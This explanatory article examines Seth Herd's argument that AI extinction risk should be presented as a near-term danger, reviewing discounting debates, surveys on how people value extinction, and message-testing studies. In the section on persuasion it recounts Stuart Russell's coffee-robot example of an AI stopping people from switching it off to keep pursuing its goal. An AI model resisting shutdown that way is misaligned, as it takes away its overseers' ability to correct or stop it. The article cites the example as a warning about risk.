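# Seth Herd's argument that AI extinction risk should be presented as a near-term danger

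## What Herd argued in 2024

Some AI researchers believe that advanced AI could kill everyone but disagree about how to explain this to the public. In August 2024, Seth Herd advised them to focus on the danger to people alive today rather than the loss of future generations, because most people give the distant future very little weight.

On 12 August 2024, Herd published *Humanity isn't remotely longtermist*, a short post on LessWrong, a forum for discussion of rationality and AI risk. In the rest of the title, he concludes that people who argue about existential risk from AGI should concentrate on the near future. Herd is a cognitive neuroscientist by background, and an undated Lifeboat Foundation biography, *Dr. Seth A. Herd*, lists him at the University of Colorado Boulder. He recounts in *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* that he studied the brain basis of cognitive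 biases for a research programme of the US intelligence agencies from 2011 to 2014, and that in 2022 he switched to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it as "a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) uses his definition. Ord put the chance of such a catastrophe from unaligned AI at one in ten over the coming century. Longtermism is the view that protecting future generations' interests should be a key moral priority, and strong longtermism makes it the key priority. Timelines are estimates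 of how soon AGI will arrive.

### The paper Herd was answering

Herd was responding to Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, dated 29 June 2024. Economists commonly argue that faster progress is good because it brings better lives sooner. To test this, Ord imagines a burst of progress that puts science, technology, the economy and moral norms permanently one year ahead of where they would have been. If quality of life is a curve that rises over time, the burst shifts the whole curve one year to the left. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* treats the value of the future as the area under that curve.

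The effect of faster progress then depends on how the curve ends. If humanity ends on a fixed date, say because an asteroid strikes, a civilisation that is a year ahead skips one year at today's quality of life and gets an extra year at the final quality, which could be much higher. If progress itself causes the end, through some technology that leads to extinction soon after its discovery, the end also comes a year early. Humanity still skips a year at today's quality but gains no extra year at the final quality. If q(0) is the value of a year now and q(T) is the value of a year at the end, being a year ahead changes the total by roughly q(T) − q(0) when the date is fixed, and by −q(0) when progress determines the date.

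Ord does not say which case applies to us, and he insists that he is not arguing that progress is bad. In a footnote he suggests a way to defend faster progress. If the final years were ten times as good as present ones, a 10 percent chance that the end date is fixed would be enough for faster progress to break even. Humanity would skip one present-day year whether or not the date is fixed, and would have a one-in-ten chance of gaining a final year worth ten present-day years.

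The conclusion depends on the far future because the benefits of faster progress begin at once while the loss comes at the very end. Anyone who discounts later years will give that loss hardly any weight. At 2 percent a year, a good year five centuries from now counts for about one twenty-thousandth of a good year today. Ord knows this, and says that many economic analyses have hidden the problem by assuming pure time preference, which gives a benefit less weight only because it comes later. He objects on moral grounds that this amounts to "robbing tomorrow to pay for today". Herd's complaint is that a case that relies on patience will not persuade most people, because he thinks they really are as impatient as those economic models assume.

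Ord's model does not require humanity's end to be distant, though. If the end is ten years away, the lost year is one the reader would otherwise have lived. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Herd welcomed the paper as something solid to cite when telling people that "progress is no good if we all die sooner!"

### The argument in five steps

Herd does not set out his argument formally, but it runs like this:

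1. Most people barely care about possibilities even twenty years away.
2. Many arguments for caution about AGI depend on possibilities at least that distant.
3. Those arguments therefore fail with most people.
4. Much doubt that AGI is dangerous is really doubt that AGI will come soon.
5. So a conversation should settle the timing first and turn to the danger afterwards.

Herd cites no research for the claim that people barely look twenty years ahead (step 1). He mentions the "sharp discounting curves" in studies of decision-making and suggests that life in tribal environments would have favoured such impatience, but he relies on neither because he finds the point "pretty obvious from talking to people and watching our political and economic practices". Political practices are weak evidence about people's values. A government that neglects a problem due in 2045 may be responding to the next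 election, or may doubt that anything it does now will help.

Herd also gives different limits for how far ahead people care. In his forum comment, he allows that people care about their children and grandchildren, "whose future they can imagine", but says they hardly care whether humanity ends after that. A grandchild born this year could easily be alive in 2100, so a warning about 2070 falls well within that limit, though far outside a twenty-year one.

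Step 1 also involves moral theory. Utilitarianism is the view that one should bring about the greatest total well-being, counting everyone equally. Herd thinks it "pretty clearly implies longtermism", though a reader objected that a utilitarian may discount the future. Most people, he says, are happily neither utilitarian nor longtermist, because they do not care that much about logical consistency. His first footnote warns fellow advocates against looking down on them for this. He writes that utilitarianism probably isn't much more logical than other value systems anyway. He adds that preferring what one's brain wants one to prefer has practical advantages over holding more consistent values that clash with felt emotions, so long as one avoids drastic inconsistency.

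Herd gives only one example, Ord's paper, to support the claim that many arguments for caution depend on distant outcomes (step 2). It is an odd choice because Ord's examples of how humanity might end do not include AI, and Ord declines to conclude that anyone should slow down. Plenty of writing about AGI does appeal to the long future, but Herd does not show how much.

Herd infers that such arguments fail with most people (step 3), but he reports no test of this. The inference also assumes, though he doesn't say so, that a listener who doesn't care about the distant future will take nothing else from the argument. But an AGI that destroyed humanity's long-term potential by causing extinction would kill everyone alive at the time, and a listener can care about those deaths while ignoring the trillions of unborn people.

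Step 4 is the most original claim in the essay, and it rests on conversations. Herd describes people who start out saying that AGI wouldn't kill humans. As they talk, it emerges that they feel this way mainly because they don't expect "real AGI" in their lifetimes. He hedges: this is "probably" behind much scepticism, and it "doesn't explain all" of it. (In the forum comment he goes further and attributes most arguments against AGI risk to differing timelines.)

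The pattern Herd describes is plausible, but research in his own field offers another explanation, which is that people who dislike a conclusion generate objections to it. In *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, Herd describes a 2006 experiment in which Taber and Lodge asked participants to evaluate political arguments and then write down every thought they'd had. Those with the strongest beliefs and the most knowledge spent 25 to 50 percent longer on arguments that went against their beliefs. They recorded six or more disparaging thoughts per argument and, on average, about half a thought that strengthened the opposing case. A person who says "it wouldn't kill us" and, under questioning, "it's decades away" may have uncovered the real reason for their doubt or may have moved to the next objection. In his third footnote, Herd reports that people who grant that AGI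 might come soon often then object that it still wouldn't form its own goals, which fits either explanation.

The advice to settle timing first (step 5) follows if Herd is right about where the doubt comes from. Someone who expects AGI in sixty years and cares little about anything that far off has no reason to think hard about whether it would be dangerous. This part of the argument does not depend on his claims about longtermist writing.

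### Which arguments count as near-term

Herd writes that many arguments for AGI safety are "longtermist, or at least long-term". A longtermist argument relies on the listener giving weight to people who do not yet exist, as in "Extinction would be a catastrophe because it would prevent trillions of future lives." An argument that is merely long-term relies only on concern about a distant date, as in "AGI could kill your grandchildren in 2080." Someone who is unmoved by the first argument may still care a great deal about the second.

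Herd recommends arguments like "AGI could arrive within ten years and kill you and your family." In debates about AI policy, "near-term" often refers instead to harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes that ruin people's reputations. Herd's argument does not concern these harms, which people can campaign against without believing in AGI.

The confusion matters because critics tend to treat AGI as a far-future concern. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from AlgorithmWatch, urge a focus on accountability and "not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions", although they say they also take long-term risks seriously. Herd would separate AGI from longtermism. If AGI is a few years away, extinction by AGI threatens today's voters, so nobody has to accept longtermism to worry about it.

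By September 2026 that kind of warning had reached the news. Until then, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), much of the backlash against AI had centred on lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres. Then Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". In response, Anthropic's alignment-science lead agreed that AI could kill humanity, and his own estimate of the chance of this in the next decade was over 10 percent. He was describing a danger that could kill his listeners soon, which is how Herd had wanted the risk presented. In practice, Herd does not strictly separate extinction from present harms. In a later post, *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, he describes his worry as AI killing everyone "after it takes a bunch of jobs".

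### How to hold the conversation

Most of Herd's practical advice is about being polite. When somebody says that AGI is a long way off, he asks readers to resist replying sarcastically that they hadn't realised the person was an expert in AI, because people cling to a position when they are called stupid. He suggests saying instead that many of the people with the most relevant expertise expect AGI pretty soon, that others think it will take longer, and that the speaker therefore assumes they don't know who is right and that it might very well be soon.

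To accept this, a listener only has to stop being sure that AGI is far away, and doesn't have to accept any particular date. People who study the question often make similarly uncertain forecasts. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a probability a little below 30 percent that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028, up from about 15 percent, and calls these guesses unstable. On that estimate, full automation by then is unlikely, but the chance is large enough for Herd's argument.

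In his second footnote, he says that keeping such discussions pleasant for everyone is "probably actually the most important strategy". He suspects that personal affinity outweighs logic on average, even for fairly intellectual people. In his view, it is better to make a few points nicely and move on to a subject the other person enjoys than to make the perfect argument while irritating them even slightly.

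Herd proposes a mechanism for this in his article on motivated reasoning. He argues that the brain mixes the reward of finding a correct answer with the reward of finding one that we or our peers like, so how pleasant the reasoning feels affects what a person ends up believing. An unpleasant conversation would then make people less likely to accept the belief it was meant to promote. In the experiments he reviews, people rated agreeable arguments higher, typically by 8 to 16 percent, but the experiments did not test whether a likeable speaker shrinks the gap. He also reports that the "backfire effect", in which balanced evidence strengthens the belief that it challenges, turned out to be real but rare. Disagreement alone therefore seldom hardens people's beliefs. Herd's view on whether rudeness does so comes from experience, not from these studies.

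Once the listener accepts that AGI might come soon, Herd turns to the danger and gives four arguments that he has seen convince people. He begins with the objection that even a very clever AI won't have free will or make its own goals. He replies that an AI needs goals to be useful, and that the result might be bad if it misunderstands them even slightly. He illustrates this with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee while it is off. Almost any other goal would give it the same reason, which is an example of what researchers call instrumental convergence. Herd admits that the speaker then has to explain that engineers wouldn't make such an obvious mistake, but he thinks the metaphor also applies to subtler ones.

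The next argument is that people often botch complex projects, especially on the first try. It appeals to ordinary experience, but it proves little unless a first failure with AGI would be hard to undo, which the speaker may have to argue separately.

Herd also likes to ask whether the listener would think it dangerous if advanced aliens were landing. The comparison quickly shows why greater intelligence might be alarming in itself. An obvious reply is that people build AI and choose what it is for, whereas nobody designed the aliens. The speaker then has to return to the coffee robot example.

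The last argument is that even if the optimists are right and AGI always follows human instructions correctly, some human will still give it very bad ones, by accident or on purpose. None of these four arguments involves future generations or depends on when AGI arrives, so each would apply just as well to an AGI built in 2080. The urgency has to come from the discussion of timing, which is why Herd puts it first.

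## How much people care about the far future

Herd's readers first disputed his remark that utilitarianism implies longtermism. They mostly did not challenge his claim that people barely care about possibilities twenty years away.

### Discounting

The commenter Noosphere89 objected that longtermism requires more assumptions than utilitarianism does. Noosphere89 argued that utilitarians can choose how quickly the weight they give to well-being shrinks with time. A utilitarian can care about the long term if their discount rate is zero or close to it, or if their discounting is hyperbolic, meaning steep at first and then flatter. But utilitarianism doesn't imply longtermism for someone who discounts exponentially at, say, 2 to 5 percent a year.

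Herd replied that moral utilitarianism is more specific than maximising some utility function. He argued that if you care about all humans equally, you should care about them equally whenever they live, and he called anyone who discounts future people a "short-termist-utilitarian". He did accept one reason for discounting, which is that the effects of today's decisions are harder to predict further into the future.

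Another commenter, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, distinguished pure time discounting, the impatience that Ord objects to, from uncertainty discounting. Someone who discounts for uncertainty doesn't care when a benefit arrives, but gives a later one less weight because it may never arrive (a supernova could happen first, for example). He added that economists often observe uncertainty discounting, or a mixture of the two, and attribute it to pure impatience.

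If utilitarianism means counting everyone equally, Herd is right that it rules out pure time discounting. Noosphere89 is also right that longtermism needs more than that, because the future must also contain a great many people whose lives we can predictably affect. Herd doesn't think the dispute matters to his argument, because most people "aren't remotely utilitarian, either". We can't learn what those people value from what utilitarianism implies.

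Exponential discounting can still be used to put a number on "barely care". It gives a benefit t years away the weight e^(−rt), where r is the yearly rate. At 3 percent a year, 55 percent of the weight remains after 20 years and 5 percent after 100. If "barely care" is taken to mean that only 5 percent remains after 20 years, r has to be about 15 percent. The rates Noosphere89 mentioned are far lower, and leave between 37 and 67 percent of the weight at 20 years. Somebody who discounted at those rates would ignore the year 3000 but care a good deal about the 2040s.

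Exponential weights also add up to a finite total, 1/r. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the entire future counts for about as much as 33 present years, however long humanity lasts, if the value of a year doesn't keep growing. Ten quadrillion people living a thousand years from now would count for about 940 people today.

Hyperbolic weights, 1/(1 + kt), fall more slowly over long periods than exponential ones. Setting k at 0.95 gives the same 5 percent at 20 years, but about 1 percent remains at 100 years, when the 15 percent exponential curve leaves less than a millionth. Over T years the hyperbolic weights add up to ln(1 + kT)/k, which has no upper limit. The first century counts as much as about 4.8 years at present weight, and the rest of the first million years as much as about 9.7. If humanity lasted a million years at a steady size, a utilitarian with this curve would give very little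 weight to any particular distant year but most of the total weight to the far future. This is why Noosphere89 made an exception for hyperbolic discounting.

It also weakens Herd's brief appeal to the steep discounting curves in decision-making studies, because strong impatience over short delays is little evidence of how people value events decades away. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) gives the example of someone who decides to swim and then hesitates at the cold water. To explain this hesitation, an exponential discount rate would have to be around 50 percent a minute. At that rate the swimmer wouldn't care about anything an hour away.

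Uncertainty makes behaviour even harder to interpret. Suppose a person is not impatient but believes that every year carries the same chance, h, of a catastrophe that would destroy a future benefit. The chance that the benefit survives for t years is e^(−ht), so its expected value falls along the same curve as it would for an impatient person. Someone who is also impatient, at rate r, gives the benefit a weight of e^(−(r + h)t), and their choices show only the sum of r and h. A 15 percent rate could be all impatience, or 3 percent impatience and 12 percent doubt. The difference matters to an advocate because evidence can reduce doubt but has no obvious effect on impatience. The "political and economic practices" that Herd relies on don't show how much of the rate comes from each.

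### How bad people think extinction would be

Asking people directly can get around this problem, if the question separates the deaths of people alive now from the loss of future generations. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) used a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit to do this. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that immediately kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order. The researchers then asked those people which was worse, the step from no catastrophe to 80 percent dead or the step from 80 percent dead to everyone dead.

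Killing 80 percent of people causes four times as many deaths as killing the remaining 20 percent, but humanity's future ends only if everyone dies. People who think the second loss is worse than the first therefore find extinction "uniquely bad", in the paper's phrase. Parfit was one of them, and he expected most people to disagree.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to five versions of the question, then repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. Among participants who gave the expected ranking, the percentages below are the shares who found extinction uniquely bad.

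| Version | What participants considered | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| Animals | It kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterilisation | It leaves people unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| Salience | It kills people, and a note asks participants to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Utopia | It kills people, but unless everyone dies humanity goes on to a very long future, better than today in every conceivable way | 77% | 67% |

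Parfit was right about most people, at least when nobody prompts them. Schubert and colleagues think that participants in the control group focused on the immediate deaths because they felt strongly for the victims. The researchers used versions about zebras and sterilisation to weaken that feeling, and both raised the share who found extinction uniquely bad, although the rise for sterilisation among Americans narrowly missed statistical significance. Results were similar in a sample of Oxford students, where the share was 37 percent in the control version and 77 percent in the utopia version. But among people who named existential risk as their most important cause, 24 of the 28 who gave the expected ranking in the control version found extinction uniquely bad.

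The control result fits Herd's argument, since it suggests that people who hear about extinction already think mainly of those who would die in it. But it doesn't show that they are indifferent to the future. Nobody dies in the sterilisation version, yet nearly half of the British participants thought that the last fifth of the population becoming sterile was worse than the first four-fifths becoming sterile. That answer is hard to explain without some concern for humanity's continuation, or perhaps a fear of growing old in a world with no young people.

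The salience result fits poorly with Herd's argument. The added four-sentence note contained no moral argument. It said that humanity could have a long future, even after a catastrophe that killed most people, and that extinction would rule this out. Adding it doubled the share in both countries. A longtermist consideration can evidently change some people's judgments in less than a minute, although judging which of two differences is greater is very different from voting or donating.

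None of these versions tests the twenty-year claim, because every catastrophe in them happens immediately.

### Where extinction ranks among other problems

More recently, researchers have surveyed people about how much priority they would give to preventing extinction. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, ran five studies in the United States and China between July 2022 and March 2024, before the warnings of 2026 reached the news. About two-thirds of participants in each country said that extinction within the next hundred years would be bad. Between 21 and 27 percent said it would be neither good nor bad, and fewer than one in ten said it would be good. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly for thinking extinction would be bad included the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to protect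 future generations, and the pain of the people dying.

The priority that people give to preventing extinction depends heavily on the question, so no single survey figure deserves much trust. When the researchers asked Americans about extinction alone, 63 percent agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". Another American sample ranked it against seven other issues, and on average it came sixth, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and above transportation and car crashes. Two further groups of Americans were asked nearly the same question, two months apart, about dividing resources between extinction risks and current problems. The average answer leaned towards extinction risks in one group and towards current problems in the other.

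The ranking partly fits Herd's view, since most of the issues ranked above extinction affect people every day. But participants ranked car crashes last, though these also affect people every day, and they ranked extinction above transportation. If people gave hardly any weight to things decades away, a risk spread over the next hundred years should have ranked lower.

Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction was. The median American estimate was 5 percent over the next hundred years, and the median Chinese estimate was 15 percent this century. A 5 percent risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.05 percent a year, so a benefit twenty years away would keep 99 percent of its weight. If people do discount the 2040s at anything like 15 percent a year, the reason can't be fear of extinction and would have to be impatience or a more ordinary doubt, such as whether they will still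 be alive or whether a policy will work.

The same studies give some support to Herd's remark that most people don't care much about logical consistency. Participants said how likely human extinction would have to be before preventing it should become society's top priority. The median answer was 30 percent in the United States and 40 percent in China. In a later experiment with 1,000 Americans, the researchers first asked half of them the same question about a risk to a city of one million people. Answering that question first lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20 percent to 9.5 percent. People who lower their threshold should be readier to treat the risk as a priority, but the average priority rating rose only from 0.54 to 0.64 on a scale from −3 to +3, a difference that chance could easily explain.

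In another experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an event by the size of its consequences. Their priorities were almost identical to those of a control group that had no training. The lesson mainly made them think extinction was less likely, with a median estimate of 5 percent against 12 percent in the control group. The researchers suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, but they acknowledge that participants may not have known how to apply the lesson to extinction.

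Other research suggests that people care more about the future than Herd allows. Coleman, in a conference poster, reports that people prefer a future with one million people alive at a time for 300,000 years to one with a billion alive at a time for 300 years. Both futures contain the same number of person-years, and participants were told to treat total happiness as equal too. Anyone who discounted later years even slightly should choose the billion people, because they all live within the first 300 years. However, participants gave up nothing by choosing the longer future, and their choice may express a wish for humanity to continue more than concern for the people in it.

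Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2023) developed the Longtermism Beliefs Scale, a questionnaire that measures how far people agree with longtermism. High scorers were more concerned about extinction, even in distant hypothetical futures, and more supportive of policies to protect future generations. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025) note that people who want to leave a better world behind them are also more likely to hold such attitudes and to act on them, for example through environmentalism. People can want to leave a legacy without being utilitarians. These findings are correlations, and they don't show how many people are strongly concerned about the far future.

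Many people agree with simple statements of principle. A reader of a forum post about Schubert and colleagues' paper thought its results clashed with a survey in which most people said future generations matter as much as the present one. The results can both be right, because people may endorse equality in principle and still not think of future generations when a question about mass death doesn't mention them. Survey wording can also inflate agreement. *The long-term future*, an attitude survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, acknowledges that its own results may be inflated, but says the order of the answers should hold, with people more willing to grant equal importance to distant strangers alive today than to people in the far future.

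### The 2026 exchange over ordinary people's values

The same question came up in February 2026 in the comments on Bostrom's post, which asks when to launch superintelligence, considering only the effects on people who already exist. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that ordinary people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom agreed that they do.

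Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, thought the omission made little difference. He argued that most people care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends, and he took falling birth rates as evidence that they put their family's material well-being ahead of having many descendants. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, disagreed. He granted that people care less about future people than about those alive today, and that their concern for "the future of humanity" isn't particularly coherent, but said it "clearly is quite strong".

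Barnett asked how anyone could test that, since almost every measure he could think of seemed to falsify it. He cited research on time discounting and personal finance, the shortage of political debate about humanity's distant future, and the decades in which people have put cheap fossil fuels ahead of concern for the climate. He also quoted Schubert and colleagues' finding that people don't find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way.

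Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Saving too little for retirement is a failure to provide for oneself, so it is little evidence of how much people care about others. People can have one child because housing is expensive and still want humanity to continue. One would expect emissions to rise even if people cared a great deal about the climate, because each country gains little from its own cuts if others don't follow. Schubert and colleagues warn, just after the passage Barnett quotes, that the answers may not reflect people's well-considered views. Barnett anticipated this last objection and called any concern that would emerge on reflection speculative.

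In his replies under Bostrom's post, Habryka gave the counterexamples of climate regulation, which extends decades ahead, and plans for nuclear waste, which cover hundreds of years. He attributed the short-term focus of most policy to the difficulty of prediction, or in other words to uncertainty discounting. He argued that extinction would be an exception because a government can be sure that it won't have a country if everyone in it is dead. He was very confident that practically any politician would call universal infertility extremely catastrophic, even if everyone lived happily until they died.

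Bostrom replied that governments spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on amenities for the current population, and that their debts may leave future generations worse off overall. He thought "benefit currently existing citizens" was a less bad description of their behaviour than neutrality between all possible future people. Habryka answered that not caring equally about future people is drastically different from being indifferent to extinction.

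The experiments support both men to some extent, but they don't justify strong claims in either direction. Most of Schubert and colleagues' control group did not give much weight to the certain loss of all future generations, which suggests that uncertainty isn't the only reason people neglect the future. Yet large majorities in these surveys call extinction bad, and many put the human future first once something draws their attention to it.

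Neither side offers much evidence for the claim that people barely care about outcomes twenty years away. Barnett says that people care especially strongly about their living children, most of whom will be alive in twenty years. His argument is about unborn descendants in the distant future, so it supports Herd's looser claim that concern fades after children and grandchildren.

### Whether indifference would survive reflection

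A commenter called Seed objected to Herd's post, arguing that people mostly don't care about possibilities twenty years out because they can't see how their present options affect those possibilities. Seed thought it would be better to ask what people would endorse if they knew all their options and had thought through the trade-offs. Philosophers call the end point of that process reflective equilibrium. In Seed's view, someone acting on behalf of people who never get the chance to do this should act on what those people would prefer if they had more context.

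Seed thought that people would also care more about consistency if they knew more about its implications, and that a vivid description of a wonderful future, and of how it depends on what we do now, might make them more longtermist. Schubert and colleagues' utopia version comes close to testing the second idea, and it had by far the largest effect. But it told participants that the future would be wonderful, whereas an advocate has to convince them. In an earlier survey by the same researchers, Americans expected that if humanity survived, its future would be only about as good as the present, and those who expected a better future thought extinction would be worse. The lesson in expected value gives Seed's view less support, although 15 minutes of arithmetic is very different from thinking through one's values.

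Herd accepted that people will care more if their decisions clearly matter, and that imagining a very good or very bad future makes them care more about it. He doubted that this was easy to apply to AGI, because serious thinkers disagree about which actions would help. Some want to slow down, while others want to develop defensive technology faster. He added that many people, himself included, think acceleration will probably produce a better world within a few years, and that shortly afterwards humanity will be dead or "sadly obsolete".

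He had also tried describing good futures, without much success. His real predictions sound like science fiction to most people, so he sometimes says only that nobody will have to work. People then worry about how they would fill their time. When he mentions much longer, healthier lives, they wonder how much longer they would want to live, though he says old people never wonder this. A study that Bostrom cites gives this some support: more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

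Herd therefore suggested that a bad future might be easier to imagine, one in which AI makes people obsolete rather than wiping them out, and they starve because they can't compete with AI wages for any job. He doesn't think this is the most likely catastrophe, but it starts from unemployment, which everybody understands. A listener could accept all of this, though, and conclude that the answer is a generous welfare state. Barnett expects something like this, with AI creating so much wealth that welfare, charity, investments and family support can easily provide for everyone. In that case, the story would frighten people without giving them any reason to want AGI built more cautiously.

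Seed replied to Herd by suggesting a single story that shows both futures. It would follow many of the same characters through the best and worst of times, and decisions made at the start would cause the differences.

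## Whether a near-term message persuades better

Scott Alexander had made a similar argument in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022). When a reader called cubefox pointed this out, Herd replied that he hadn't seen the essay, that his own argument was the same, and that it had become more urgent because many people's timelines had shortened dramatically in the two years since.

### Alexander's case and the replies

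Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, was writing for effective altruists, who look for the most effective ways to help others. He complained that many of their discussions of AI began by asking people to value descendants in the year 30,000 as much as themselves. Yet the researcher Ajeya Cotra had forecast a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2052, where "transformative" means changing the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Alexander's "deliberately inflammatory" summary was that if you are under about 50, unaligned AI might kill "you and everyone you know".

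That message doesn't depend on disputed philosophy, and it protects the speaker from the charge of neglecting people who are suffering now. It also directs objections to the most important question, whether there is a high chance that everyone will die soon. A longtermist opening invites an argument about whether anyone can predict their effect on the year 30,000. Alexander made an exception for philosophers who are motivated by future generations, and thought they should say so. His message could work well even if Herd were wrong that much of the doubt is about timing.

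The philosopher William MacAskill, author of the longtermist book *What We Owe the Future*, replied that the best message depends on the person and the setting. He wanted to promote both longtermism and the idea of existential risk and see how each caught on. He said that the educated public had reacted about equally well to the two in tests by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. The three most successful messages were a warning that your children or grandchildren are uncomfortably likely to face some grave threat, a call to prepare for pandemics and other risks to "humanity's long-term future", and a message about a good future for our children's children and their children. When the researchers asked how much the government should prepare for each of about ten risks, AI came last.

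A respondent disputed this reading and concluded that risk messages had done better, because the first two messages stress risk much more than longtermism. The respondent has a point, since a warning about your grandchildren doesn't depend on caring about strangers in the far future, and it falls within the limit Herd allows. But it doesn't present the danger as close, and none of the three messages mentions AI.

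MacAskill also objected, independently of the tests, that advocates should promote their goals and not merely the means, because the means can stop serving the goal. For example, people who give up beef for their health may eat more chicken, which doesn't help an advocate who wants to spare animals. Similarly, if AI progress slowed for ten years, people who had joined out of fear of imminent death might lose interest, and the advocates who had recruited them would get a bad reputation. He also worried that some people would decide they wanted AI sooner. Herd's suggested wording partly avoids the reputational problem, since advocates who say only that AGI might come soon aren't proved wrong if it comes late.

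Other commenters doubted that the near-term message was more persuasive. One, who often talked with newcomers to effective altruism, found that they took longtermism seriously more readily than the idea that AI might kill them personally. Another pointed out that "you might die" is urgent only if the probability is at least around 1 percent, whereas a longtermist would still think AI extremely important if the risk were 0.1 percent over thirty years. He called the usual arguments for a high probability "brittle". The near-term message therefore replaces a disputed philosophical claim with a disputed factual one, which some listeners will find just as hard to accept.

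Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor, agreed with Alexander that existential risk grabs the attention of most people outside the movement. But he thought that people already convinced need hopeful visions of the long-term future to protect them from burnout and fatalism. He also thought such visions might reach religious people, since Christians who expect an eternal afterlife may not personally fear extinction but might care that a longer human future would contain more souls to save. Two commenters with Christian upbringings said this argument had made no sense to them, although one remembered his father regretting not having had more children for that reason. Another commenter suggested appealing to stewardship, the duty to use God-given abilities wisely. Miller said his suggestion about hopeful visions was a guess, and he warned that a future full of machines would repel many of the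 people he hoped to reach.

### What message tests have found

To test Herd's claim directly, researchers would tell some people that AGI could kill them and their families within ten years, tell others that extinction would prevent trillions of future lives, and compare how much each group changed its mind. The studies below test only parts of the claim.

Rethink Priorities' *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism* (2024), which reports three pilot studies, comes closest to the old dispute over labels. In one study, about 1,200 British adults saw names and short descriptions of several causes and rated how much they liked each on a seven-point scale. AI safety averaged 6.00, global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95 and longtermism 4.75. These results suggest that about 78 percent of people would rate AI safety above longtermism. In a second study, about 2,100 Americans saw names, descriptions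 or both. Longtermism did poorly in every version and was the item people most often chose as their least liked.

This supports Alexander's advice to avoid the word "longtermism" and fits badly with MacAskill's impression that longtermism does as well as existential risk. However, the American study described longtermism abstractly, mentioning effects "hundreds or thousands of years away", while its description of catastrophic risk reduction listed pandemics, nuclear war and asteroid impacts. People may have preferred the second description for its concrete examples rather than its shorter time horizon. British respondents also liked longtermism slightly on average, scoring it above the neutral midpoint of 4. Liking a cause is also different from being persuaded that AI is dangerous.

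The remaining pilot study, of about 1,400 Americans, varied how each cause was worded. Half read about making advanced AI safe "through research and regulation", and half read about preventing threats from AI that could cause human extinction. Neither version included a timeframe for the danger. Across all the causes, people generally liked the more alarming or radical versions less, but they liked pandemic preparedness equally well when the description mentioned "the destruction of humanity". Rethink Priorities suggests that Covid had made such language seem less alarmist. If so, people may tolerate talk of extinction better once they have seen a smaller disaster of the same kind.

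The researchers also set up prediction markets on six of the results, and four of the forecasts were wrong. MacAskill's warning that it is easy to misjudge messages without testing them also applies to Herd and Alexander.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked which messages would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, but ranked fourth of the six themes among 18- to 24-year-olds.

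This result counts against trying to mobilise the public with extinction alone, but it doesn't show that Herd's version would fail. Trippenbach and colleagues interpret it as a failure of "diffuse or long-term threats" without "immediate personal stakes", which Herd's message is meant to supply. The method also measures only relative appeal, so a message can come last in every set and still change minds when people hear it alone.

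To explain the result, they argue that people engage more with things they can relate to themselves, which would favour "you and your family" over trillions of unborn people. But they also argue that reminders of death make people defensive, which would count against telling anyone that AI might kill them. They say the slogan "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" is likely to provoke this reaction, but acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI.

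An event at Harvard in March 2026, centred on the book with that title, gives a small reason to doubt the prediction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares 89 attendees' answers before and after a talk, a two-sided conversation and questions. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while among self-described experts 20 percent lowered it and nobody raised it. But people who choose to attend such an event are unusually willing to think about death by AI, and the study had no comparison group.

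According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Hoes and Gilardi found that stories about existential risk raised people's concern about catastrophic risks without lowering their concern about current ones. This gives campaigners one less reason to choose between the two subjects, and some now combine them. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that worries about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance may be the "gateway" to concern about extinction risk.

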